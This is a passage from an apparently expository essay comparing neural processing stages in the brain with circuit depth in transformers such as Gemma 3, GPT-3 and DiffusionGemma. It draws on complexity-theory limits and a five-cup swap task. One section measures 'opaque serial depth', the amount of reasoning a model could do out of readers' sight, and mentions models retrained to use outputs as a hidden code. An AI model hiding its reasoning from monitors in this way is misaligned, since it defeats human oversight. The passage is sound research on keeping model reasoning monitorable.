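The eleven stages also overlap, since each passes on results before it has finished its work. *The time course of visual processing* reports an experiment in which each photograph was followed by a mask, a second image that interferes with the processing of the first. Accuracy rose with the mask's delay and levelled off at 40 to 60 milliseconds. Early areas thus seem to go on extracting useful information for several times longer than the 10 milliseconds they take to send their first results.

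### Deep networks and the unrolling argument

Artificial networks for recognising objects soon grew much deeper than this. AlexNet, which won the ImageNet image recognition contest in 2012, has eight layers. Residual networks (ResNets), which won in 2015, commonly have 50, 101 or 152. At 10 milliseconds per layer, a brain would take half a second to get through 50 layers and about a second and a half for 152.

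In *Bridging the Gaps Between Residual Learning, Recurrent Neural Networks and Visual Cortex*, Liao and Poggio (2016) contrasted the half-dozen areas of the ventral stream with the 1,202 layers of an experimental ResNet. They proposed that the brain makes up for having few areas by using each one repeatedly.

Their argument starts from the way a ResNet works. Each layer calculates a change and adds it to what it received:

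$$h_t = h_{t-1} + K_t(h_{t-1})$$

Here $h_t$ is the activity after layer $t$, and $K_t$ is the calculation that layer performs. Normally every layer has its own $K_t$. If all the layers use the same $K$, a stack of $n$ layers gives the same result as a single layer that runs $n$ times, feeding its output back to itself.

Suppose $h$ is a single number and $K$ moves it halfway to 10. An input of 2 becomes 6 after one layer, 8 after two and 9 after three. Running a single layer three times produces the same numbers. Drawing the repeated layer as a stack, with one copy per run, is called unrolling. Looped transformers rely on the same equivalence.

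Liao and Poggio tested how much accuracy a network loses when its layers have to share one $K$. They used CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel colour images in ten classes. Networks with shared weights kept most of their accuracy. A recurrent network with two model areas, each connected to itself and to the other, beat ordinary ResNets that had more parameters. Its accuracy rose as the researchers increased the number of time steps from 2 to 10.

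This makes it plausible that a brain with few areas can do what a deeper network does. It also explains how the brain could manage with fewer connections, since it doesn't need a new set for every step. But these experiments compared networks that run for about ten steps, so they don't show that a small recurrent network can replace one with 1,202 layers.

An area that runs ten times takes as long as ten areas in a row, so unrolling doesn't give the brain any more time. Liao and Poggio estimate that one step of their model corresponds to 20 to 50 milliseconds in the brain, which allows three to seven steps in 150 milliseconds. Each step typically contains two layers of artificial neurons, for a total of 6 to 14 layers. Recurrence can therefore explain how half a dozen areas do the work of a dozen or so layers in this time, but not how they could do the work of hundreds, unless a neural step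 does much more than an artificial layer.

### Pictures that take 30 milliseconds longer

If the brain reuses its areas to recognise difficult pictures, it should take longer to recognise them. Kar et al. (2019) looked for this delay in monkeys. They used 1,320 images of ten kinds of object, including bears, chairs and planes. Some objects were partly hidden, distorted or set against confusing backgrounds. Each image appeared for 100 milliseconds, and after a short gap, the viewer chose between two objects. Two monkeys and 88 people did the task.

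The researchers then gave the same images to AlexNet, which has no feedback connections, and sorted the images by how its performance compared with the monkeys'. They measured performance in d′, a scale on which 0 means guessing. On 266 "challenge" images, the monkeys beat AlexNet by at least 1.5. On 149 "control" images, the two were within 0.4 of each other. The researchers saw no obvious difference between the two groups of images.

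Kar et al. recorded from 424 sites in the monkeys' IT cortex. For every 10-millisecond window, they trained a simple classifier to identify the object from the neural activity, and noted when it became as accurate as the monkeys. The median time was 115 milliseconds for control images and 145 for challenge images.

A late start does not explain the delay, because IT neurons began responding to both groups at practically the same time, with a median difference of 0.17 milliseconds. Neurons in V4 showed no significant difference either. The delay was still about 24 milliseconds when the researchers matched the images for contrast and other simple properties, and about 28 milliseconds when the monkeys watched without having to choose. A similar delay appeared in older recordings from monkeys that had never learned the task.

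At 10 milliseconds a stage, 30 milliseconds would be three more stages. Kar et al. think the signals spend this time in recurrent circuits, and the way the artificial networks failed fits this explanation. The activity of AlexNet, through which signals pass only once, predicted 44% of the explainable variation in IT responses between 90 and 110 milliseconds, but less than 20% later, when many of the challenge images were being solved.

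A mask shown right after a 67-millisecond image hurt performance on challenge images much more than on the other group, with a gap of 0.81 in d′ between the two groups. The gap disappeared when images lasted 267 milliseconds. If masks mainly interrupt feedback, as many researchers believe, we would expect this result. But masks may also interrupt slow processing that doesn't involve feedback.

Kar and DiCarlo later ran a stronger test by interfering with the feedback directly. They silenced part of the monkeys' prefrontal cortex, which exchanges signals with IT, and the monkeys became worse at recognising objects. Neuroscience News' *Neural Pathway Crucial to Successful Rapid Object Recognition in Primates* quotes their conclusion that this recurrent network is critical for rapid recognition.

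Kietzmann, Spoerer and colleagues (2019), in *Recurrence is required to capture the representational dynamics*, found signs of recurrence in people. They used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields of brain activity, to track how several regions of the ventral stream responded to 92 pictures over the first 300 milliseconds. They compared how similar the responses to different pictures were at each moment. Distinctions between categories spread from earlier regions to later ones, and from later regions back to earlier ones.

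They then trained artificial networks to reproduce these changing patterns. A plain feedforward network gives one fixed response per layer, so, for a fair comparison, they also built feedforward networks whose activity could grow over time. Networks with sideways and backward connections still matched the brain data much better than these feedforward networks with the same number of parameters.

This is good evidence that the human visual system uses feedback within 300 milliseconds, but weaker evidence about the first 150. A network may need feedback to match how brain activity changes, but not to detect an animal. *Beyond core object recognition* distinguishes ordinary views of objects, which people can largely recognise in one pass, from partly hidden ones, which seem to need recurrence. Kar et al.'s results make this distinction somewhat less clear, because many of their challenge images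 look ordinary.

Very short glimpses can also make the brain take longer. In *Ultra-Rapid serial visual presentation reveals dynamics of feedforward and feedback processes*, people saw pictures in quick succession. When each picture was visible for less time, the first wave of activity peaked earlier, but information about categories peaked later in high-level areas. The researchers think feedback to the early visual cortex makes up for the interrupted first pass. A single pass through a fixed stack of layers takes the same number of steps for every picture, so it can't compensate in this way.

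### The shallow brain hypothesis

Everything so far assumes that signals have to travel from V1 to IT before the brain can use them. Suzuki, Pennartz and Aru (2023), in *How deep is the brain?*, point out that every area of the cortex, high or low, has direct connections to structures below the cortex, such as the thalamus and the brainstem. They argue that the entire cortex is like one giant layer in relation to these structures.

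Their main example is the control of eye movements. V1, the parietal cortex and the frontal eye field are usually described as successive stages, but each also sends signals directly to the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps steer the eyes. V1 can therefore influence an eye movement without waiting for the other two. Suzuki and colleagues suggest that structures below the cortex combine simple features from low areas with complex ones from high areas, letting the brain avoid much of the delay of a long hierarchy.

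The University of Amsterdam's *A new theory sheds light on the shallow structure of the brain* (2023) describes fast, shallow processing that exists alongside slow, deep processing and provides shortcuts for it. The theory is compatible with the brain having a processing hierarchy and using it to recognise complex things.

A shortcut to the midbrain is useful only if the area sending the signal has already extracted the information the brain needs. V1 mostly responds to simple features such as edges, which are rarely enough to tell a deer from a bush. Suzuki and colleagues answer that a single patch of cortex can do a lot of processing. A column, a small vertical unit of cortex, contains about 10,000 neurons with recurrent connections, and a signal may cross several layers of cells within it. That is a fair reply, but it moves some of the depth into the column instead of removing it, because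 any loops a signal makes there take time.

They also cite shallow artificial networks that do about as well as deep ones on some standard tests, such as recognising handwritten digits. This is weak support, because digits are far easier to recognise than animals in natural scenes.

They predict that as an animal learns, the neurons that project out of the cortex take over from the slow hierarchy and do the job faster. Fabre-Thorpe and colleagues found no such gain on the animal task after three weeks of training. This doesn't rule out the prediction, because adults have been recognising animals all their lives and may have formed the faster routes long ago. A better test would compare how quickly people recognise entirely new categories early and late in learning.

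The hypothesis still rests mainly on anatomy. Suzuki, Pennartz and others have since built a computer model that combines parallel cortical and subcortical processing. Mendes Lima's *Shallow Brain Hypothesis* presents it as a possible direction for AI. Experiments on brains are still needed to find out how much they rely on this arrangement, because a model can only show that it works.

Even if Suzuki and colleagues are right, the brain's serial depth isn't necessarily small, because it depends on the longest path, and shortcuts only make the shortest path shorter. ResNets also have shortcuts, because each layer adds to what it receives. Part of the input can therefore reach the top of a 152-layer ResNet almost unchanged, but the network is still considered deep.

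### Which number to use

Counting the brain areas a signal passes through gives about six steps, but this leaves out the neurons it crosses within each area and any repeat passes through the same area. The count is therefore a poor estimate of the number of steps, though it is a reasonable way to describe the brain's anatomy.

Counting stages works better because it ties the number of stages to a time. A signal crosses about ten layers of neurons to get from the eye to IT, and 11 to 22 stages fit between the LGN's first response and the ERP signal. The second figure is a maximum, and the brain may not need a chain of neurons that long to spot an animal. Sutskever's comparison of 100 milliseconds of brain activity to ten layers therefore has decent support as a count of steps.

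Layer counts are the least reliable of the three as a guide to how much depth recognition requires. Kar et al. also tested four networks with more than 20 layers, including ResNets with 50 and 101. These left 81 to 121 challenge images unsolved, compared with AlexNet's 266, and predicted IT's late responses somewhat better. But CORnet, a recurrent network with four model areas, left about as few unsolved. Since networks with four areas and with 101 layers can reach similar results, neither number can be the depth that the task requires.

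## Counting the serial steps in one forward pass of Gemma 3

Layer counts are a poor guide to serial depth in language models too. Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, has 26 layers, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that one forward pass takes at most 4,490 serial steps, while Redwood Research calculates 1,954.

Because a layer is an imprecise unit, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use one from the theory of computation instead. They then don't have to decide, for example, whether normalisation, which rescales a token's state to keep its numbers within a reasonable range, is a separate layer or part of a neighbouring one.

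### Circuit depth

A circuit breaks a calculation down into small operations, called gates, and connects them with wires that never loop back. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. The circuit depth of a function $f$ is the depth of the shallowest circuit of permitted size that computes it:

$$\text{depth}(f) = \min_{\text{circuits } C \text{ for } f}\;\; \max_{\text{paths } P \text{ in } C} \text{length}(P)$$

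The limit on size excludes circuits that are shallow only because they are impossibly large, such as a lookup table of every possible input and its answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues let the number of gates grow no faster than a polynomial in the model's parameter count. Redwood Research allows up to $10^{26}$ gates, probably about a million times more than the largest current models need.

Because the formula takes the minimum over all circuits that compute a function, circuit depth is a property of the function, not of any particular program for computing it. Calculating it exactly is practically impossible, since nobody can search through all the circuits. Both groups instead construct one circuit that computes the function and measure its depth, which gives an upper bound on the true minimum.

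Most of the depth comes from addition. A gate takes at most two inputs, so a circuit adds a long list of numbers in pairs, then adds the resulting sums in pairs, and repeats until one number is left. Eight numbers take three rounds, and $k$ numbers take $\lceil \log_2 k \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. Gemma 3 1B represents each token with 1,152 numbers, so adding them takes 11 rounds.

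Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the method on a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units, and one output. Each unit in the first hidden layer uses two gates in sequence, one to multiply the input by a weight and one to apply a simple nonlinear function. Each unit in the second hidden layer adds four to the depth, one to multiply its four inputs by their weights, two to add the results, and one to apply the function. The output adds three, one to multiply and two to add. The depth is $2 + 4 + 3 = 9$, although most people would say this network has two or three layers.

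### Two counts for the same model

Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers. In 22 of them, called local layers, a token can attend only to the most recent 512 tokens. In the other four, called global layers, it can attend to the whole text, up to 32,768 tokens. Adding up the contributions takes 9 rounds for 512 tokens and 15 rounds for 32,768.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow two kinds of gate. One combines two numbers by an operation such as addition, multiplication or taking the larger. The other applies a function to a single number. With these gates, a local layer takes 169 steps: 71 for attention, 28 for the feed-forward part, 17 for each of four normalisations, and 2 for adding the results back to the token's state. A global layer takes 181. Looking up the input token adds 19 steps, and calculating a score for each possible next token adds 29:

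$$19 + 22 \times 169 + 4 \times 181 + 29 = 4{,}490$$

Redwood Research allows a gate to be any function that turns two 32-bit numbers into one. The model's weights are fixed, so a single gate can multiply two inputs by their weights, add the results and apply a nonlinear function. Gemma stores its numbers in 16 bits, so one 32-bit wire can carry two of them, and the first gate in a sum can combine four numbers instead of two. A weighted sum over 1,152 numbers then takes 10 gates in series, compared with 12 under the stricter rules.

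Attention in this model runs as four parallel copies, called heads, each of which works with 256 numbers per token.

| Step in a local layer | Gates |
|---|---|
| Compute queries, keys and values (sums over 1,152 numbers) | 10 |
| Compare queries with keys (sums over 256 numbers) | 9 |
| Apply postponed scaling and an exponential | 2 |
| Add up the values from 512 tokens | 10 |
| Divide by the total weight | 1 |
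| Combine the four heads (sums over 1,024 numbers) | 10 |
| Normalise and add to the token's state | 3 |
| Feed-forward part: first sums (over 1,152 numbers) | 10 |
| Apply postponed scaling and a nonlinear function | 2 |
| Feed-forward part: second sums (over 6,912 numbers) | 13 |
| Normalise and add to the token's state | 3 |
| Total | 73 |

In a global layer, adding up the values takes 16 gates instead of 10, which brings the total to 79. The output takes 32, mostly because the model has to find the highest score among 262,144 possible tokens, and comparing them in pairs takes 18 rounds. The whole pass is therefore

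$$22 \times 73 + 4 \times 79 + 32 = 1{,}606 + 316 + 32 = 1{,}954$$

More powerful gates explain only some of the gap between the two totals. Much of it comes from Redwood Research's more efficient circuit. A normalisation multiplies every number in a token's state by a common factor, as well as by some fixed weights. Redwood's circuit can therefore keep working with the unscaled numbers while a parallel branch calculates the factor, and apply it later. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' rules also allow this, but in their count the four normalisations and a fifth inside attention take 82 of a local layer's 169 steps.

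Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program to count the steps. It takes a few seconds instead of several hours, but it misses some simplifications. For example, it may count five gates for adding a constant to a sum of six products, when four are enough because the constant can be included in the sum as a seventh item. For Gemma 3 1B, the program counts 5,728 steps, about 28% more than the count by hand.

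### A rough formula, applied to GPT-3

For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, $d$ numbers per token and a text of $S$ tokens, Redwood Research gives an approximate depth of

$$D \approx L \times \big(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17\big)$$

This gives 1,976 for Gemma 3 1B, about 1% more than the detailed count. GPT-3 has 96 layers, 12,288 numbers per token and a maximum text of 2,048 tokens, so

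$$D \approx 96 \times (4 \times 14 + 11 + 17) = 96 \times 84 = 8{,}064$$

Six long sums account for 76 of the 84 gates in each layer, and everything else takes the remaining 8. Three of the sums run over the 12,288 numbers of a token's state and take 14 gates each. The other three run over the 128 numbers in an attention head (7 gates), the 2,048 tokens of the text (11), and the 49,152 numbers inside the feed-forward part (16).

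The number of serial steps grows only logarithmically with width and text length, so neither makes much difference. Doubling GPT-3's width would add four gates in series to each layer and raise the total by less than 5%. Extending its maximum text from 2,048 tokens to about a million would add 11%. This is a small exception to the rule, stated by He and colleagues, that longer input widens a circuit without deepening it. The rule holds exactly if a gate can take any number of inputs, but two-input gates need another round each time the text doubles.

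Adding layers has a much larger effect, because 50% more layers means 50% more depth. So layer counts are a reasonable way to compare transformers of similar design, even though we can learn little from them about how much happens inside a layer.

### Permitted depth and used depth

These numbers are upper bounds on the serial steps an architecture permits in one forward pass. They depend only on how the parts of a model fit together, so a Gemma 3 1B with random weights, which can't write a sentence, has the same bound of 1,954 as the trained model.

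A trained model may leave much of its available depth unused. As in a ResNet, each layer adds to what it receives, so a model could compute an answer in its first ten layers and pass it through the remaining layers almost unchanged.

Training can also teach a model to use its depth better. Some researchers have trained models to do several steps of reasoning in a single pass instead of writing them out. Redwood Research points out that this doesn't change the depth, since the model has the same layers. Pachocki (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, reports that models reason better without a chain of thought when pretraining has made them better at predicting text. Two models with the same depth can therefore differ greatly in what they can do in one pass.

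### Which intermediate results can people read?

Both groups made these counts to find out how much reasoning a model can do that people can't read. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation between intermediate results that people can read. To calculate it, we mark the readable points in the circuit and find the longest path that doesn't go through any of them.

In an ordinary language model, every written token is a readable point, so the path starts again at each token. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning therefore has the same opaque serial depth as one that writes a single token after an equally long text.

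What should count as readable is less obvious. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two tests. We could check whether someone who sees an intermediate result can answer questions about the model's reasoning, or look at what training rewarded, since a model that learned to imitate human text will probably use words in their ordinary sense. Redwood Research makes the second test stricter. The model must have learned to produce these outputs from material that people understand, and its developers must not have added outputs without a human meaning or retrained the model to use existing ones as a code for something else.

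Under this rule, a chain of thought counts as readable even if later training has turned it into gibberish. Redwood Research accepts this because it wants developers to be able to calculate opaque serial depth before they train a model. But a low depth doesn't guarantee that anyone can follow the model's reasoning.

The choice of readable points can affect the bound far more than the choice of gates. DiffusionGemma, another Google model, starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times. Between revisions it passes on the current tokens and a list of numbers for each position. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) used the automatic program to calculate the model's opaque serial depth in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*. The bound is 23,571 if people can read those numbers, but 608,016 if they can't, because the longest path then goes through all 48 revisions.

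To find out which figure fits better, Engels and colleagues cut each list to the eight most likely tokens for that position. The model did as well as before on tests of mathematics, science and programming, which is good evidence that it doesn't need to pass on much more than a few candidate words. Redwood Research still classes the model as deep, because it doubts that such methods can fully replace readable text and expects them to work less well on larger models.

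### Layers and depth in current models

The table uses Redwood Research's rules. The figures for the three larger Gemma 3 models and GPT-3 come from the rough formula. For Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and Kimi K3, the table gives only an upper limit, because Redwood puts every open model that writes a chain of thought at 17,000 gates or less.

| Model | Layers | Depth in gates |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 1,954 |
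| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | about 2,800 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | about 3,900 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | about 5,300 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 61 | at most 17,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61 | 12,200 to 17,000 |
| Kimi K3 | 93 | at most 17,000 |
| GPT-3 (2020, not open) | 96 | about 8,100 |

Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated figures of 4,490, 6,206, 8,754 and 11,662 by hand for the four Gemma 3 models. These are 2.2 to 2.3 times those in the table, so the models compare in about the same way under both sets of rules.

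The layer counts for the Kimi models come from LMSYS (2026). Forkast gives 92 layers for Qwen3.8, another large Chinese model. Companies with closed models rarely publish layer counts, but Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* puts the most advanced models at around 100 layers. That is still about the usual number six years after GPT-3.

In Kimi K3, 69 of the 93 layers keep a running summary of the text and update it with every new token, instead of looking back at each earlier token separately. Raschka (2026) notes in *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week* that its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, keeps these 69 layers and changes only the other 24. If one of these 69 layers processes the text one token at a time, its serial path is as long as the text. But a parallel circuit can compute the same function with only moderately more depth than ordinary attention needs, and circuit depth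 is defined by the shallowest circuit that computes the function. Circuit depth can therefore be much smaller than the number of steps a chip performs in sequence.

Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their feed-forward weights for each token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that this makes models shallower. Their program gave 4,096 for a mixture with 11 billion active parameters (those used for a given token) and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, which uses all its parameters for every token. But the mixture had 28 layers and a text of 512 tokens, while Gemma had 48 layers and a text of 128,000 tokens, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the experts. In Engels and colleagues' figures for the newer Gemma 4, the mixture has the higher number. At the same text length, the program gives 21,235 for the 26-billion-parameter mixture and 13,750 for the 31-billion-parameter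 model without experts. Both figures are upper bounds, so the mixture could still be the shallower of the two.

### How fast depth grows

Redwood Research finds that depth across open models rises with roughly the 0.26 power of the number of active parameters, so a model with ten times as many active parameters is only about 1.8 times as deep. Developers put most of the extra parameters into making each layer wider.

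Redwood Research uses this to project how depth will grow at the frontier. The computing power needed for training depends on the number of active parameters multiplied by the amount of training text. If developers increase both at the same rate, active parameters grow with the square root of computing power. Depth grows with about the fourth root of active parameters, and so with the eighth root of computing power. Training runs have been using about five times more computing power each year, which gives

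$$5^{1/8} \approx 1.22$$

or 22% more depth per year. At that rate, depth doubles every three to four years.

Open models have grown more slowly than projected. Starting from GPT-3's 8,064 gates in 2020, the projection gives about 27,000 for 2026, well above Redwood Research's ceiling of 17,000 for open models. One likely reason is the move to mixtures of experts, which adds parameters without making all of them active. The projection may be more accurate for closed models, although Redwood would be surprised if any closed model it knew of exceeded twice the ceiling for open ones. Developers can also depart from the trend quickly by running the same layers more than once.

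### A loop that adds thousands of steps

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has the same number of layers as Kimi K2.5 and 35 fewer than GPT-3, yet its depth is at least 12,200. Nearly all of this comes from a small calculation called the Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm, which adjusts a table of numbers until every row and every column adds up to 1. It divides each row by its total, which changes the column totals, then divides each column by its total, which changes the row totals again. It repeats these two steps many times, and each round needs the result of the previous one.

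Each time the model runs this algorithm, it takes about 100 gates in a row, and it does so twice in every layer:

$$100 \times 2 \times 61 = 12{,}200$$

The table contains only 16 numbers, and the algorithm has no learned parameters. The algorithm balances the table the same way whatever the model is working on, so it can't plan or solve a problem. Redwood Research regards the high count as a flaw in its own definition.

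The number of steps also depends heavily on the size of the gates. If a gate could take two 256-bit inputs instead of two 32-bit ones, its inputs could together hold exactly sixteen 32-bit numbers. A whole run of the algorithm could then happen in one step, reducing 12,200 steps to 122. But gates this large could also contain small trained parts of the network, so other rules would have to change too. Redwood Research suggests that a better measure might give more weight to paths that involve more computation.

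Redwood Research reports, however, that removing the loop shortens the longest path by only 25%, to between 9,000 and 13,000 gates. That is about 150 to 210 gates per layer, compared with 84 in GPT-3. Other long calculations must therefore run alongside the loop, and they may not be as trivial.

### Which unit matches a neural stage?

A neuron can combine signals from thousands of others in a single processing stage, because charge from many synapses builds up on the same membrane at the same time. A circuit that adds inputs in pairs would need 14 gates in sequence to add 10,000 of them. A gate is therefore too small a unit for comparing a transformer with the brain.

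A layer is too large, since it contains six long sums that have to happen one after another. The closest match is a single long sum together with whatever simple function follows it. GPT-3 has 576 of these in series. If each unit took as long as a neural stage, a forward pass would last very different times depending on which unit we chose:

| Unit | Number in series in GPT-3 | Time at 5–10 ms each |
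|---|---|---|
| Layer | 96 | 0.5–1 second |
| Long sum | 576 | 3–6 seconds |
| Gate, by Redwood's rules | 8,064 | 40–80 seconds |

Even the long sum only loosely matches what a neuron does. In four of the six sums, the model multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, much as a neuron's synapses make some inputs stronger than others. The other two, in attention, multiply signals by other signals, which would probably take a circuit of several neurons. But a neuron whose branches first process their own inputs may do the equivalent of two sums in one stage. If every neuron did so, GPT-3's 576 sums would correspond to 288 stages, or about 1.5 to 3 seconds.

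So a pass through GPT-3 allows at least about as many serial steps as a brain can take in half a second, and probably several times more. We can only find out whether a trained model uses these steps by testing what it can work out before it produces any text.

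## Following a long series of swaps: a task that can outgrow the layers

To find out how many steps a model can do in one pass, we need a task we can make as long as we like. Suppose five cups stand in a row, each hiding a different object. Someone swaps two cups at a time and, after $n$ swaps, asks where each object is. The obvious method is to update the row after every swap, which takes $n$ serial steps. For 97 swaps, this method takes one more step than GPT-3 has layers.

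Theorists use this task and similar ones to study what a transformer can't do in a single forward pass. Their main argument depends on an unproven assumption and applies only when the series of swaps is long enough.

### Circuits that don't get deeper

The gate counts for Gemma 3 apply to one model at one text length. Complexity theory covers how a circuit has to grow as its input gets longer. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits can solve with the same depth at every input length and a size that grows at most polynomially. These circuits have AND, OR and NOT gates, as well as majority gates, which switch on when more than half of their inputs are on. Gates can take any number of inputs. Majority gates let a circuit count, so it can add, multiply and sort in a fixed number of steps.

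A forward pass fits this description because a model has the same number of layers for every text. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) gives the intuition for attention, which takes a weighted average over all positions. TC0 circuits can do the sums and divisions this requires in constant depth. The proof lets the model's numbers get longer with the text, but only in proportion to the logarithm of the text's length. Without such a limit, a single number could hold an entire text.

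NC1 is the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with depth that grows logarithmically with input length. Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1, because a small tree of two-input gates can replace a majority gate. Nobody knows whether NC1 contains any problems outside TC0.

### Why five cups and not four

In 1989, David Barrington proved that following five cups through a series of swaps is complete for NC1. This means that any method for following the cups can be used to solve every problem in NC1 after a simple translation.

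The translation expresses logic as shuffles of cups. Let A rotate the cups in positions 1, 2 and 3, so that each cup moves to the next position and the last moves to the first. Let B do the same for positions 3, 4 and 5. Suppose we do A, then B, then undo A, then undo B. The cup that started in position 2 ends up in 3, the one in 3 ends up in 5, and the one in 5 ends up in 2. If we skip A and its reversal, B and its reversal cancel out and every cup returns to its place. The same happens if we skip B and its reversal.

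Suppose we do A only if a statement $x$ is true, and B only if $y$ is true. The shuffle changes the order of the cups only if both are true, so it computes "$x$ and $y$". The result is also a rotation of three cups, so it can take the place of A or B in a longer shuffle. Each level of nesting makes the shuffle four times as long. A formula with ten levels becomes $4^{10}$ rotations, or about a million.

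With four cups, the same trick produces two simultaneous swaps instead of a rotation. If we use those as the next A and B, everything cancels. He and colleagues note that fixed-depth circuits can follow any set of moves in which the nesting ends in cancellation like this, so TC0 circuits can track four cups however many swaps there are.

If a transformer with a fixed number of layers could follow five cups through any number of swaps, the complexity classes TC0 and NC1 would be the same. The standard conjecture is that they differ, which would make such a transformer impossible, but this has not been proved.

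An unconditional version applies to models that round every number to a fixed number of bits, however long the text gets. One pass of such a model falls in a smaller class, AC0, which has no majority gates. Two cups are then enough to show the limit. If each move either swaps them or leaves them alone, their final order depends on whether the number of swaps is odd or even, which AC0 circuits provably can't determine for long inputs. Real models do use a fixed number of bits, usually 16, but this may be precise enough for counting at the lengths they handle.

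### Ten rounds for 1,024 swaps

We don't have to go through the swaps in order. Any stretch of swaps has a combined effect on the row, which we can work out without knowing how the cups stood when the stretch began:

| Moves | Effect on A B C D E |
|---|---|
| Swap positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
| Swap positions 4 and 5, then 1 and 4 | E B C A D |
| All four swaps | E C A B D |

One person can work out the first row while another works out the second. In the second row, the last cup moves to the front, the first to position 4 and the fourth to the end. Making the same moves on B C A D E gives the third row.

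As with the facts about who taught whom, we can merge neighbouring stretches of swaps in pairs, so 1,024 swaps take 10 rounds instead of 1,024 updates in a row. The number of rounds grows very slowly with the number of swaps, but it has no upper limit, so no fixed depth is enough for every length.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, show how a transformer can do this. Their construction works for any task in which a machine with a fixed number of possible states reads its input one symbol at a time. The cups are such a task, with 120 possible arrangements as the states. For $n$ symbols, the construction needs

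$$L = 4\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 5$$

layers, or 45 for 1,024 swaps. A looped version, which reuses the same eight layers for every round, needs 89.

If each swap takes one token, we can turn the formula round to find the longest series that a given number of layers can handle:

| Layers | Swaps |
|---|---|
| 32 | 64 |
| 80 | 262,144 |
| 96 | 4,194,304 |

Merrill and Sabharwal give higher figures for 32 and 80 layers, 107 and about 440,000, because they leave out the rounding up. GPT-3's context window holds at most 2,048 tokens, and a series that long would need 49 layers. GPT-3 has 96, about twice as many as the task requires if the model has the right weights.

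### What training finds

Training may not find the right weights. To test this, Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers on 100 million series of up to 1,024 moves. Each move was one of the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce, and the model had to give the arrangement after every move. They recorded how far into a series each model remained at least 95% accurate, and kept the best result from several runs.

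For models with 6 to 24 layers and 512 numbers per token, the results followed

$$L \approx 4.8 \log_2 n - 15.8$$

so each doubling of the series took about five more layers. On this line, 6 layers can follow about 23 moves and 24 layers about 310. The construction would need 41 layers for 310 moves, so the trained models did better than the one designed by hand, at least at these lengths. The line fits well ($r^2 = 0.93$), although it rests on only seven depths.

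Making a model wider helped much less. With 6 layers and a width of $w$, the longest series a model could follow was about $7.2 \log_2 w - 41.7$ moves. To go from 23 moves to 46, we could add five layers or make the model nine times as wide. If the formula held far beyond the four widths tested, a 6-layer model would need about 500 trillion numbers per token to follow 310 moves.

Models tested by He and colleagues got further on the same task with fewer layers. They lost track after about 8 moves with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. The longest series used was 128 moves, so the true limit for eight layers could be higher than 110. Merrill and Sabharwal's line gives only about 31 moves for eight layers. Both groups found that deeper models get further, but we can't predict how far from the number of layers alone.

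Training fails to find some shortcuts. He and colleagues also trained models on a different set of 60 moves, for which a circuit of fixed depth can follow a series of any length. After 128 moves, their models were right only a quarter of the time, as we would expect from a model that gets part of the answer by counting and guesses the rest.

Altabaa and colleagues saw the same pattern when they compared the results of training with seven theories of what transformers can do. Predictions that a task is hard came true much more often than predictions that it is easy. For example, telling whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones is in TC0, but their transformers couldn't learn it even on the training data. A failure to learn a task also doesn't confirm the theory that predicted it. Several of the theories class this task as impossible for a transformer, but the trouble seems to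 lie in the training.

### Tasks that may have no shortcut

Merging works for the cups because the effect of any stretch of swaps, however long, is one of only 120 arrangements. Other tasks don't have such short summaries. Suppose the task is to find the output of a circuit with a thousand wires, described one gate at a time. To summarise the middle of the circuit without knowing its input, we might have to give the result for each of the $2^{1000}$ possible settings of the wires.

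Evaluating a circuit and checking whether a set of simple if-then rules is consistent are both complete for P, the class of problems that an ordinary program can solve in polynomial time. Merrill and Sabharwal explain that a transformer can't solve such problems in general, even if its depth grows with the logarithm of the text length, unless every problem in P has a fast parallel solution. Liu and colleagues' argument about hard Sudokus depends on the same open question.

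It can be hard to tell whether a task has a shortcut. Checking whether a path connects two points in a network has one, although it seems to require following the path. We can first find all pairs of points joined by at most two links, then use these to find all pairs joined by at most four, and so on. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction for this needs 18 layers plus two for each doubling, so 80 layers could handle about two billion points.

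That figure concerns only depth. For $n$ points, the construction uses $n^2$ tokens to describe the network and $n^3$ blank tokens as working space. Two billion points would take about $10^{28}$ tokens. A text of 2,048 tokens has room for only 12 points, so text length limits this method long before the number of layers does.

### Writing the steps out

A model that writes down the new arrangement after every swap has to work out only one swap per pass. It needs about $n$ written tokens instead of more layers. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the range of solvable problems depends on the length of the chain. The table includes a tighter result for short chains from their 2025 paper:

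| Length of the chain for an input of length $n$ | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| No chain | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to $\log n$ | Still only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to $n$ | At least every task with a fixed number of states, including the cups |
| Any polynomial in $n$ | Exactly the problems in P |

A short chain adds nothing, even though the same number of extra rounds through the layers is enough for the cups. This is because a written token carries so little information. If the model chooses between two words at each step, a chain of ten tokens has only 1,024 possible versions. A wide circuit can try them all at once and keep the one in which every token is what the model would have written. A circuit can't replace the extra rounds this way, because a token's state is far too large to try every possibility.

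The last row of the table is based on a simulation of a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer. Each written token stands for one step of the machine. The proof idealises attention, slightly generalises the normalisation that real models use, and shows only that suitable weights exist.

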